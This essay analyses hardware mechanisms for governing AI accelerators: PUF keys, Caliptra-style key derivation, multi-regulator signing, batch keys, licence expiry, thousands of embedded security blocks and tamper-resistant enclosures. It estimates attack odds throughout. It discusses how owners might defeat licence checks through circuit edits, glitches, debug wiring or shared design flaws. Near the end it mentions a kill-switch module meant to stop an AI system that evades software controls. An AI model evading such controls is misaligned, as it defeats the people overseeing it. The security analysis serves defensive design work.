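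Getting the same string every time is difficult. Heat, voltage and ageing all change the readings, and a single wrong bit produces a useless key (Bellemare 2024, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*). Suppose each reading of a bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Taking the majority of five readings cuts the error rate to about 0.9%, but a 256-bit key would still contain about two wrong bits on average. Designers therefore ignore the least stable bits or store extra data for correcting errors. Attackers have also targeted the correction step.

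One design got stable readings by applying a high voltage to pairs of transistors until one of each pair broke down permanently. This was in effect a return to storing the key, and researchers later recovered it with very high accuracy by using an electron microscope to see which transistors had broken.

A PUF key is also exposed whenever the chip uses it. Petrie and Aarne note that the key passes through wires and registers, where an attacker might read it with a tiny probe or a laser. Bellemare describes two defences. Masking splits the key into random pieces and calculates with those, so power measurements reveal much less about the key. Redundancy repeats the calculation and compares the results, which can catch injected faults. Both slow the chip's security circuit, but that matters little for a circuit that signs only a few messages a day.

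Even a perfect PUF proves only a chip's identity. If an owner edits the licence circuit without altering the PUF, the unlocked chip still passes the identity check. Tee and Happel's hardware fingerprints have the same limitation. They leave no stored key to steal, but small-scale tests cannot show whether they would tell 50,000 chips apart.

### A different lock on every copy of the same file

Designers can also build a PUF into a protective enclosure, for example by deriving a key from the electrical properties of a wire mesh in its walls. Breaking the mesh changes those properties and destroys the key. To disable the accelerator as well, designers have to use the key to encrypt something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware.

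Each enclosure has its own key, but the firmware encrypted with those keys is the same for every device. Petrie and Aarne warn that this defence may fail against a sophisticated attacker, who would need to get the firmware only once to unlock every device. A single dishonest employee of the chipmaker could leak it.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest encrypting the settings used to tune an accelerator. If these settings differ from chip to chip, a leaked set is much less useful. The attacker would then want the tuning procedure, which could produce working settings for any chip. The maker's engineers presumably have that procedure. A designer who relies on encryption therefore has to check whether the encrypted data, as well as the key, is unique to each chip.

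### What do Apple's and Caliptra's chips still share?

Both designs give each chip a secret of its own, but a good deal remains common.

| Component | Apple's Secure Enclave | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Main secret | Different in each device | Different in each chip |
| Additional secret | Common to all devices with the same processor | Unique or common, as the maker chooses |
| Boot ROM | Common to a processor type | Common to a chip model |
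| Authority over firmware | Apple | The chipmaker and, if required, the customer |

Apple devices also hold a secret called the GID, which is the same in every device with a given processor, such as the A15. Someone who extracted it could defeat any protection on those devices that relied on the GID alone, but data protected with a UID would stay safe.

In Caliptra, the additional secret encrypts the seed stored in the fuses. CHIPS Alliance prefers a PUF for this but allows a key common to a whole class of chips. Losing a common key would weaken every chip in the class, although the attacker would still have to read the encrypted seed from each one. According to the specification, designers should assume that a secret built into the common design has little value at first and none after a number of quarters. An attacker can destroy one chip to read such a secret, and nobody will notice that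 the chip is missing.

For location verification, the most useful feature of both designs is that software can use the main secret but cannot read it. This makes it much harder for a smuggler who exploits a firmware flaw to copy every device key before a shipment leaves.

Caliptra also ties keys to firmware. At start-up, the chip combines a secret, S, with the firmware's digital fingerprint, h, to make the key with which that firmware signs. For versions 10 and 11 the keys are

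K₁₀ = f(S, h₁₀) and K₁₁ = f(S, h₁₁),

where f is a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. An attacker who exploits a flaw in version 10 may gain control of K₁₀, but can't work out K₁₁ without S. Once version 11 is out, the regulator can reject anything signed with K₁₀. A flaw that every chip shares therefore spoils the keys of one release and leaves the chips' underlying identities intact.

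Deriving keys from a fingerprint of the software works only if the boot ROM takes that fingerprint correctly. Since the A13, Apple has used a separate circuit, the Boot Monitor, to fingerprint the Secure Enclave's operating system. This is meant to give altered software different keys even if the boot ROM has a flaw. A maker of governed accelerators could copy this design, but it protects only the keys. An attacker who controlled the main firmware could still run the accelerator without a licence, but could not attest that it was running genuine firmware.

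Caliptra's threat model leaves out attacks that open the chip's package, which is reasonable for a cloud company protecting its own machines. A regulator who adopted the design would need to add protection against the chip's owner.

### Should several parties have to sign?

No choice about what the chip stores will help if someone steals the regulator's signing key. Petrie proposes joint signing, for instance by two-thirds of an approved list of regulators. The chip accepts the licence once it counts enough valid signatures from different regulators.

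Suppose that each regulator has a 10% chance of losing control of its key to a thief during the chips' lifetime. Suppose also that each has a 10% chance of becoming unable or unwilling to sign. If these events are independent, the risks are:

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can forge licences | Chance that honest owners cannot get licences |
|---|---|---|
| The only regulator | 10% | 10% |
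| All 3 regulators | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 regulators | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 regulators | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring all five regulators to sign gives the best protection against theft but lets any one of them shut down the whole system. Requiring three of the five protects much better against both theft and shutdown than relying on a single regulator. However, if all five keep their keys in the same model of security hardware, the keys are not independent, and one flaw in that hardware could expose them all.

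Joint licences also achieve little if the chipmaker alone can sign firmware that ignores them. Caliptra can require two signatures on its firmware, one from the chipmaker and one from the customer who owns the machine. For a governed accelerator, the factory could make a regulator the second signer instead of the customer. A thief would then need both keys to sign firmware. Both parties could still approve a release that contains an honest mistake.

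Caliptra can also store fingerprints of up to four of the maker's elliptic-curve keys in its fuses and retire a compromised key. It can require a post-quantum signature alongside the elliptic-curve one, in line with CIRG's advice on hybrids.

Another option is to make brief access to a key less useful. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, each licence must be signed for a fresh random number from the chip, and the chip's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. An intruder who controlled the signing system for an hour could approve only the requests that chips had already made. With Petrie's numbered licences, the intruder could use that hour to sign enough licences for 50,000 chips to run for their entire lifetimes.

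Makers could similarly make each firmware signature valid for only one chip. A release signed by mistake, like Nvidia's driver 470.05, would then be far less useful to owners of other chips. But the maker would have to sign millions of files instead of one, and a key in constant use is harder to keep in secure storage.

### How small should a batch be?

*Embedded Off-Switches* also recommends different licence keys for different batches of chips. If a maker divides 1 million chips into 20 equal batches, one stolen key unlocks 50,000 chips instead of all of them.

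That is a twentyfold improvement, but it may not be enough. A training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, so a state that owned a whole batch could carry out the run with one stolen key. To keep every batch below the 3,200 chips needed for a run at the EU's threshold, the maker would need at least 313 batches.

How the maker distributes the chips matters as much as the number of batches. A state that buys 100,000 chips from the same production run might get two complete batches. If the maker mixes the batches before sale, the state gets a few chips from each:

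| Number of batches | Chips in each batch | Of the state's 100,000 chips, freed by one key | Keys needed to free 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |

With 20 mixed batches, one key still frees enough chips for the smaller training run. With 100, it doesn't.

All of this assumes a thief has to steal each key separately. If the regulator keeps 1,000 keys in one vault, or calculates them all from one master secret, one break-in exposes them all. A regulator would probably gain more from five well-separated vaults than from 1,000 keys in the same building.

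Batch keys are also harder to use when the public key is wired into the silicon. The factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil, and would need at least one different mask for every batch. Setting the key in fuses is easier, but it brings back the risk of someone setting it wrongly. However many batches there are, a flaw in the firmware or boot ROM that they all run still lets an attacker unlock every chip.

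### Can expiring licences force owners to install a fix?

A regulator can press owners to update their firmware by writing a minimum version into every licence, as Petrie and Aarne propose. If version 10 has a flaw, new licences require version 11, and a chip still on version 10 stops when its old licence runs out. This works for machines without an internet connection, since an owner can deliver the update and the licence by any route, including a cable that carries data only inwards.

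An owner can ignore an update until the chip's licence expires. With a three-month licence, that allows up to three months, enough for a complete 90-day training run. A six-day licence would reduce this to six days at most. If the chip measures the licence in clock cycles instead of calendar time, the owner can make it last longer by leaving the chip idle.

The method works only against flaws that leave the licence check intact, such as one that lets an owner hide what a chip is computing. Like CNAS's similar proposal, it puts no pressure on an owner whose chips can run without a valid licence.

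Designers can move the licence check into its own small circuit, which makes a firmware flaw less likely to disable it. But nobody can update a circuit, so a mistake there would last as long as the chip.

### Could an attacker switch off everyone's chips?

Besides the risk that one break frees every chip, an off-switch might let one break disable every chip, including those of law-abiding owners. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, made this objection in August 2025 in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

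Reber called kill switches "single points of failure" and a gift to hackers. He compared a kill switch to a remote control for the parking brake that the car dealer keeps, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia's GPUs run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres.

The Clipper comparison supports only part of the argument. Blaze's attack let users escape the government's control, but it did not let outsiders disable anyone's telephone. The government's database of keys is a closer parallel, because it would have given attackers a single valuable target.

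Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill does not involve a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban. The clause does answer the objection for location checks, but not for offline licensing or for the stricter licensing bill that Representative Foster plans for 2027.

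For licensing, the best defence is to give the chip no "off" command. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, a chip runs while it has a valid licence and stops when the licence expires. A thief with the regulator's key can issue extra licences but can't order a chip to stop. To disable everyone's chips through the licensing system, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or keep licences from reaching owners. The paper proposes storing encrypted backups of the key in different places, and issuing licences that last for days in case delivery is interrupted. In an emergency, owners could receive licences by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device.

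This makes a sudden shutdown much harder, but not a slow one. If licences last six days and expire at evenly spread times, an outage would stop half the chips within three days and all of them within six. Ninety-day licences would make most outages harmless, but would also let an owner who had found a flaw go up to 90 days without having to fix it.

Forced updates are more dangerous than the licences themselves. A thief with Nvidia's signing key could already sign firmware that ruins an H100, so the key is a single point of failure. But for now, a cautious owner can wait to see what an update does to other people's machines. If the regulator requires every owner to install each update within six days, a malicious release could spread to most chips before anyone understood the damage. Requiring a second party to test and sign each release would reduce that risk.

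Reber's parking-brake comparison raises a problem that better security cannot solve. The authority holding the key may itself decide to stop someone's chips, since an off-switch exists to make that possible. Joint signing at least prevents one government from changing the rules alone. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a chip should always be able to run at some reduced speed, whatever the regulators decide. They point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in this reduced-speed mode without the owners' cooperation.

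The right minimum speed is hard to choose. At 10% of full speed, 50,000 accelerators would do the work of 5,000, more than the 3,200 needed for a 90-day run at the EU's threshold. To prevent that run, the minimum would have to be below about 6%, and a hospital that depended on its chips might find that little better than having them switched off.

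## Does putting many separate locks in each chip help?

If a chip has only one licence check, its owner can unlock it with a single successful circuit edit, however carefully the regulator manages its keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of separate checks into each accelerator. Attackers in computer security normally need only one attack to work, but the paper argues that an attacker facing thousands of checks on the same chip would have to defeat every one.

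### How one block works

Each lock is a small circuit called a security block, which controls something simple that the chip cannot do without. Suppose chip 17 has 10,000 of them, and block 400 routes data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. The block works like this:

1. When chip 17 powers up, block 400 has an allowance of zero and passes no data.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number.
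3. A small processor on the chip collects the numbers from all 10,000 blocks, and the owner sends them to the regulator.
4. The regulator signs each number separately and returns 10,000 licences.
5. Block 400 checks the signature on its own number and adds to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops passing data again.

The owner can tamper with the messages in steps 3 and 4 but gains nothing, because a licence for one block doesn't work on another. An old licence works again only if the block generates the same number twice. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block used two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new number matched any earlier one would be about 10^-25.

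The blocks take up very little space. Checking an elliptic-curve signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, so a whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But the regulator would have to produce 500 million signatures each time it renewed the licences for 50,000 chips.

### Thousands of edits on one chip

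An owner with an ion beam would have to disable each block without damaging the circuits around it. Suppose each edit works with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of defeating all n blocks is then q^n. If 99% of edits work and the chip has 1,000 blocks, this is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one chip in 23,000. For half the attacked chips to survive, 99.93% of the edits would have to work.

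Time is as much of an obstacle. At an hour per edit, 1,000 edits would take six weeks of continuous beam time. At $100 an hour, they would cost $100,000, more than the price of a B300. Even if the owner could do one edit a minute, editing 10,000 blocks would take a week.

A voltage glitch is more worrying, because it can reach many blocks at once. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests that each block run its checks at random times, so that one pulse cannot coincide with every block's check. Blocks could also have glitch detectors that reset the allowance to zero.

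All this assumes that a few intact locks make the chip useless, which depends on what the blocks control. Chipmakers already sell accelerators with some faulty processing units switched off. If each block controlled only one such unit, an owner who defeated 99% of the blocks could run the chip at about 99% of full speed. With 1,000 blocks and q = 0.99, an attack leaves ten blocks locked on average. If the chip needs every block, almost every attack fails, but if it can work with 20 blocks locked, more than 99% of attacks succeed. The blocks therefore have to control functions that the whole chip depends on. The paper recommends auditing the layout to check that every path for data or calculations passes through several blocks.

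A chip that needs every block to work is also more likely to fail for honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting a valid licence, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a fault at each renewal.

### The same flaw in every copy

The formula q^n works only if defeating one block doesn't help with the next. But all 10,000 copies of a circuit share any mistake in its design. For example, some counters jump to their largest value when reduced below zero. If the designer forgot to prevent this, an owner who found a way to trigger it could give every block on every chip an enormous allowance.

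Let c be the chance that the design has a flaw that opens every block. The chance that an owner can unlock a given chip is then

c + (1 − c)q^n.

With q = 0.99, and a 5% chance of a shared flaw chosen for illustration, this gives:

| Blocks on the chip | No shared flaw possible | 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% |
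| 10,000 | almost 0% | 5% |

Adding blocks beyond about 1,000 barely reduces the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw, which would be a class break.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) says the main objection to relying on duplicate defences is that anyone who can defeat one will have no trouble with a second copy. This is true of design flaws but not of ion-beam edits, since each edit takes time and may ruin the chip. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) reached a similar result with a model of a motor controller that had three encrypted communication channels. Giving each channel its own key could greatly increase an attacker's work, but could not make up for a seriously weak encryption system.

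Some shared weaknesses lie outside the blocks. A thief with the regulator's signing key could license every block, unless the regulator had divided its chips into batches or required joint signatures. Factories also test finished chips through test wiring that can set the contents of circuits all over the chip. An owner who turned that wiring back on, as Aedan Cullen did with the RP2350's debugging functions, might be able to fill every allowance at once.

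### Different kinds of block

*Embedded Off-Switches* suggests mixing several designs on each chip to make a shared flaw less likely. The maker could also produce several physical layouts of one design. An attacker with an ion beam would then have to map each layout, but a logical mistake in the design would still appear in all of them. Blocks that work in different ways offer more protection.

| Kind of block | What it avoids relying on | Its own weakness |
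|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve signature on a random number | Secrets stored in the chip | A mathematical break, or a faulty random number generator |
| Signature on a block number and a counter | Random numbers | The owner may cut off the high voltage that records each used licence |
| AES-256 with a secret key | Public-key mathematics | Someone may measure the secret or steal the regulator's list |
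| Large stored secret with no cryptography | All cryptographic methods | Each licence gives away part of the secret |

The last kind works like a long password that the regulator reveals a little at a time. Before sale, the maker stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the regulator a copy. Each month the block picks 50 positions at random and opens only if it receives the right bits for those positions. After 100 licences, the owner may have seen half the bits. By the paper's calculation, the owner would then have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

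That may be too optimistic, because some challenges will happen to cover mostly bits the owner already knows. If the block picks new positions after every wrong guess, the owner has on average a 3/4 chance of getting each bit right, and a (3/4)^50 chance, or about one in 1.8 million, of getting all 50. A correct guess would then take about three weeks, which is less than the month it gains the owner. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits would increase the time to around 500 years.

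Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for designers choosing each defence to be strong where the others are weak. These blocks come close to that. Better mathematics does not help an attacker against a block with no cryptography, and imaging a chip reveals nothing secret in an elliptic-curve block. If an attacker needed a separate $100 million project for each of three kinds of block, a class break would cost $300 million, or $6,000 per chip for 50,000 chips. But if all three kinds used the same faulty counter, the first $100 million might be enough to break them all.

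### Do separately built versions fail separately?

Engineers have long hoped that separate teams working from the same specification would make different mistakes, so that a majority vote among their programs would nearly always be right. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more.

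Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests, but this happened in 1,255. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers.

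Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, but a recent repeat with AI programmers had a similar result. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

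Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. A vote among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have brought. When the same model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than a third of what independence would have brought.

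These programs were short, and the tests gave every version the same random inputs. The owner of a governed chip would choose inputs deliberately and could send a different one to each kind of block, so the owner would need a flaw in every kind, but not necessarily the same flaw. Shared mistakes would make the flaws easier to find. For example, someone who had found the cosine error in one student's program would have known what to look for in the others.

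Suppose each of three kinds of block has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that lets an owner open it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three kinds have one is 0.8%. If the same mistake always affects all three, that chance is 20%. The experiments suggest that the true figure would lie between these, but they can't show where. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the failure rates are extremely low.

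Using several kinds of block also increases the risk of sabotage. An attacker has to open every kind to unlock the chip, but jamming just one may be enough to stop the chip from working. If each of the three kinds had an independent 20% chance of a flaw that let an outsider jam it, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be 49%.

### Removing the shared flaw

A small block is much easier to check than a whole accelerator. With formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a design follows its specification for every possible input, including rare ones that tests would miss. Davidad, who helped develop the flexHEG proposal, says in his talk *flexHEG* that HACMS, a US military research project, showed between 2013 and 2017 that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs "in the software domain". Petrie and Aarne report that the security code on Nvidia's control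 processors also appears to have a formal proof.

A proof could show, for example, that a counter never jumps from zero to its largest value. It would not stop a glitch or help if the specification were wrong. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit elliptic curves, a fully verified block that used one could meet its specification and still accept a forged licence.

Publishing the design lets more people look for mistakes. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposal recommends open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. A state could probably obtain a secret design anyway, so publication may help defenders more than attackers. But if several chipmakers used the same open design, one flaw could unlock all their chips. Attackers and chipmakers can also use AI to search published designs for flaws. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes AI agents that find and reproduce vulnerabilities in the firmware and circuit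 code of hardware roots of trust.

A maker can also pay people to attack the design. A developer's poster at the chip conference Hot Chips (2023) reported that a team with full access to the TrustForge hardware security module had attacked it for three months and found no vulnerabilities, but Raspberry Pi's contest produced several attacks on the RP2350. An accelerator maker could put a few hundred blocks on a cheap test chip and offer a prize long before it built the accelerator. Laboratories could use the same chips to measure q, since each chip would have hundreds of blocks they could try to edit. They could not measure c this way, because a contest might have no winner only because nobody had looked in the right place.

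### Are 40,000 transistors enough?

Ansari thinks the transistor budget for each block "appears tight". Experience with smartcards and payment terminals shows that protection against attacks that use power measurements or glitches takes up space. Designers would need to add glitch detectors, make calculations take the same time regardless of the data, and use masking.

Every kind of block needs protection against glitches. AES blocks also need masking, but the main kind does not because it holds no secret to protect.

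Even if Ansari is right about the size of each block, the chip as a whole has room to spare:

| Transistors per block | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.05% of an H100 | 0.5% |
| 120,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 400,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

Even if each block were ten times larger, 1,000 of them would fit in the space that the original proposal allows for 10,000. At q = 0.99, 1,000 blocks are enough to make a complete set of edits extremely unlikely to succeed. The harder part may be fitting blocks into crowded parts of the chip without slowing down the signals there, which could complicate the layout, according to the paper.

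### One guarded processor instead

The flexHEG design instead uses a single guarantee processor inside a protective enclosure. Ansari considers this easier to harden because designers can concentrate their defences on one boundary, whereas embedded blocks are exposed all over the chip. But the processor is a single point of failure. It also has to handle all the data entering and leaving the accelerator, and nobody has published how much that would reduce performance.

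The best existing enclosures protect small security processors. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. An accelerator's enclosure would also have to let out the chip's heat, which may mean openings for air or coolant.

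A designer can seal a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop, but an attacker who opens one gets more accelerators. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72. If opening any enclosure took $1 million of laboratory work, an attacker would pay about $14,000 per accelerator for a sealed rack and $1 million for an accelerator sealed on its own. An owner who wanted 50,000 accelerators would have to open about 700 racks.

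But if the enclosure detected the attack and disabled everything inside, the owner would lose all 72 chips, worth about $5 million at B300 prices. Sharing an enclosure spreads the laboratory cost over more chips, but it doesn't reduce the fraction of chips destroyed by failed attacks.

Large enclosures are also hard to maintain. An enclosure should stay sealed for security, but the more accelerators it contains, the more likely it is that at least one will need repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares.

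They also suggest using three processors from different makers, which would run the same instructions and vote on the result, to avoid depending on one processor. The experiment by Ron and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this might help. In it, 44% of single programs failed at least one of the million tests, compared with 32% of groups of three that decided by majority vote. This modest improvement is more relevant here than the large fall in average failures, because an attacker would look for the rare inputs that make the majority fail. Requiring all three processors to agree would be safer, but then any one of them could stop the accelerator.

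A chip could have both embedded blocks and an enclosure. Its owner would then have to get through the enclosure without setting off the tamper response and edit thousands of blocks. Neither defence would help if the blocks accepted a forged licence, because the licence would arrive through the ordinary data connection.

### Prototypes in 2026

In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described chips that need a licence to run as a proposal, but some related mechanisms exist as working circuit code. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a module that monitors the data a GPU writes to memory. When the module detects a 64-byte message with the right cryptographic code, it slows the GPU down or shuts it off. Forzani added the module to two GPU designs, TinyGPU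 and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine messages and rejected replayed ones. The module would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

Forzani designed the module to stop an AI system that evades software controls, not to restrain the chip's owner, which it would do badly. The GPU runs until an "off" message arrives, so an owner could keep it running by blocking the message. The owner would also have only one module to cut out. The module contains a secret key, and if a maker put the same key in every chip, an attacker who read it from one could switch off all the others.

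Another Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), looked at which part of a GPU to restrict. Malek found that cutting off some of the shared memory banks, which supply data to the processing cores, effectively limited performance in simulations. Malek then designed a circuit that could do this while the GPU was running. Access to those banks might be a suitable function for security blocks to control, if an owner could not get useful work from the remaining banks.
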